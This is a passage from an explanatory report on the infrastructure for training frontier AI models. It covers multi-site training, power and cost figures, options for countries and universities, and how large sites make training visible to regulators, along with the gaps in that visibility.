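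Engineers can reduce the wait by sending some gradients while the GPUs are still calculating others. They can also let each site train alone for many steps between exchanges, but the sites' copies of the model then diverge.

Many operators use RoCEv2 within a cluster, a protocol that lets one machine read another's memory directly over Ethernet. *ScaleAcross* (2026) notes that RoCEv2 doesn't naturally extend over long distances. To address this, Microsoft connects its sites with a dedicated optical network, which Data Center Frontier's *Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta and the Rise of the Distributed AI Supercomputer* describes in detail.

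Splitting training across sites can also increase energy use. In many earlier methods, every site exchanges its updates directly with one central point. *PowerScale* argues that this uses a lot of energy, most of it avoidable, and proposes grouping sites that are close together and have power available.

Several campuses a moderate distance apart can together have as much computing capacity as one very large site. Epoch estimates that by June 2026, Google's sites in Omaha, Papillion and Lincoln, Nebraska, and nearby Council Bluffs had about 510,000 H100 equivalents between them. Abilene had about the same number at one site. Google's four sites are close enough for delays between them to be well under a millisecond, but there is no public confirmation that Google has used them for a single job.

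Linking sites reduces the power each one needs, but not the density of the racks. Microsoft's Fairwater sites use racks of 72 GPUs, and each site is far larger than an ordinary data centre. In principle, a company could assemble 208 MW from seven converted sites of 30 MW, or from 70 halls of 3 MW. Seven sites with fast links seem feasible for a rich company, but seventy halls would need a great deal of private fibre, and the slowest hall could delay all the others.

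Public experiments in training across sites are still much smaller than frontier scale. *GeoPipe* (2025), for instance, describes a test on 64 Huawei accelerators in three data centres. The best evidence for large jobs is what Microsoft and Google have announced or built, but neither has published enough to show how much performance it loses by training across sites.

### Countries and universities with older halls

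A country that has only older data centres can still host frontier-scale training if it builds a new site. The suitability of its older buildings seems to have little effect on whether it can attract such a project. For example, Epoch estimates that the DayOne Nusajaya site in Johor Bahru, Malaysia, had computing power equal to 280,000 H100s by April 2026, or about 110,000 GB200 GPUs. Epoch expects a Stargate site in the United Arab Emirates to reach 250,000 H100 equivalents in December 2026 and 2 million in 2028. A site at Sines in Portugal had only 32,000 H100 equivalents in April 2026 but is projected to have 470,000 in late 2027.

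Money is a larger obstacle. Epoch puts the capital cost of the first 110,000 GPUs at Colossus 2 at $9.1 billion, or about $83,000 per GPU, including its share of the site. At that rate, one row of 576 GPUs would cost about $48 million, which a large university or national research programme might afford. A 30 MW site filled with such rows would cost about $1.2 billion.

A smaller cluster can train smaller models, but it can't easily make up for its size by running longer. A job that keeps 100,000 GPUs busy for 90 days would take about 21 months on 14,400 GPUs and 43 years on a single row of 576, even if the smaller clusters worked just as efficiently.

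Universities could pool their GPUs. *Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge* (2026) proposes using idle GPUs at many institutions, each of which would train locally and coordinate with the others over ordinary networks. Those networks are slow and unreliable, and every institution has its own firewalls and software. For now, the approach looks more promising for fine-tuning, where researchers adapt an existing model to their own data, than for training a frontier model. Linked training also has a legal advantage because each site can keep its data within its own jurisdiction and share only the updates, as *ScaleAcross* points out.

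Renting is usually simpler. Even leading AI companies do it. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* reports that Anthropic agreed in May 2026 to use all of that site's 340 MW. A government that rents capacity abroad has less control over it, which may defeat the purpose if it wants independence from foreign suppliers.

Inference can run in many more places than training. Each copy of a trained model serves its own users, so copies in different buildings don't have to exchange gradients or wait for each other. An operator can add one rack, or a few air-cooled servers, wherever a hall has room. Dense racks are still useful for inference because the largest models run better on 72 closely linked GPUs, but a company needs only a few at each site. Moving inference to older halls could also free the largest sites for training.

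### What large sites mean for oversight

A government can more easily find out who trains the most powerful models if training takes place at a few large sites. A job on 100,000 GPUs needs 250 to 290 MW, and a site of that size has substations, rows of chillers and often a power plant, all of which are hard to hide. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* presents a public database of such sites, compiled from satellite images, permits and other open sources. If outsiders can find the sites this way, a regulator with legal powers could also inspect them.

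A regulator can locate a data centre without knowing what its computers are doing. Epoch warns that a large data centre may run many jobs at once or serve several users, so a regulator can't infer the size of any one training run from the site's total power. The developer may also be a different company from the owner. SpaceXAI owns Colossus 2, for example, but Anthropic and the software company Cursor use it too. A regulator would need records of who used the chips and for how long, which have to come from the operator or the cloud company.

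Some sites are also harder to measure from outside. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes estimating IT power from the available evidence, often by counting cooling equipment. New Carlisle has no external cooling plant, so Epoch uses regulatory filings and other sources there.

Epoch generally includes sites only if they will have at least about 100 MW of IT power. A site just below that could hold about 48,000 GB200 GPUs, with more computing power than the largest known site had in September 2024. Several such sites linked for one job could match a much larger campus, and each would attract less attention. *Agora* describes training over the internet on hardware that no single operator owns. If that ever worked at frontier scale, a list of large buildings would not show it. The slow links make this unlikely soon, but it would be risky to base long-term oversight on that alone.

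The Texas audit shows how much disclosure depends on legal authority. ERCOT says 95% of the projects in the audit answered its questions about energy, water and ownership. It asked more than 400 projects for permission to publish their individual answers, and by 3 December only six had indicated that they were open to it.
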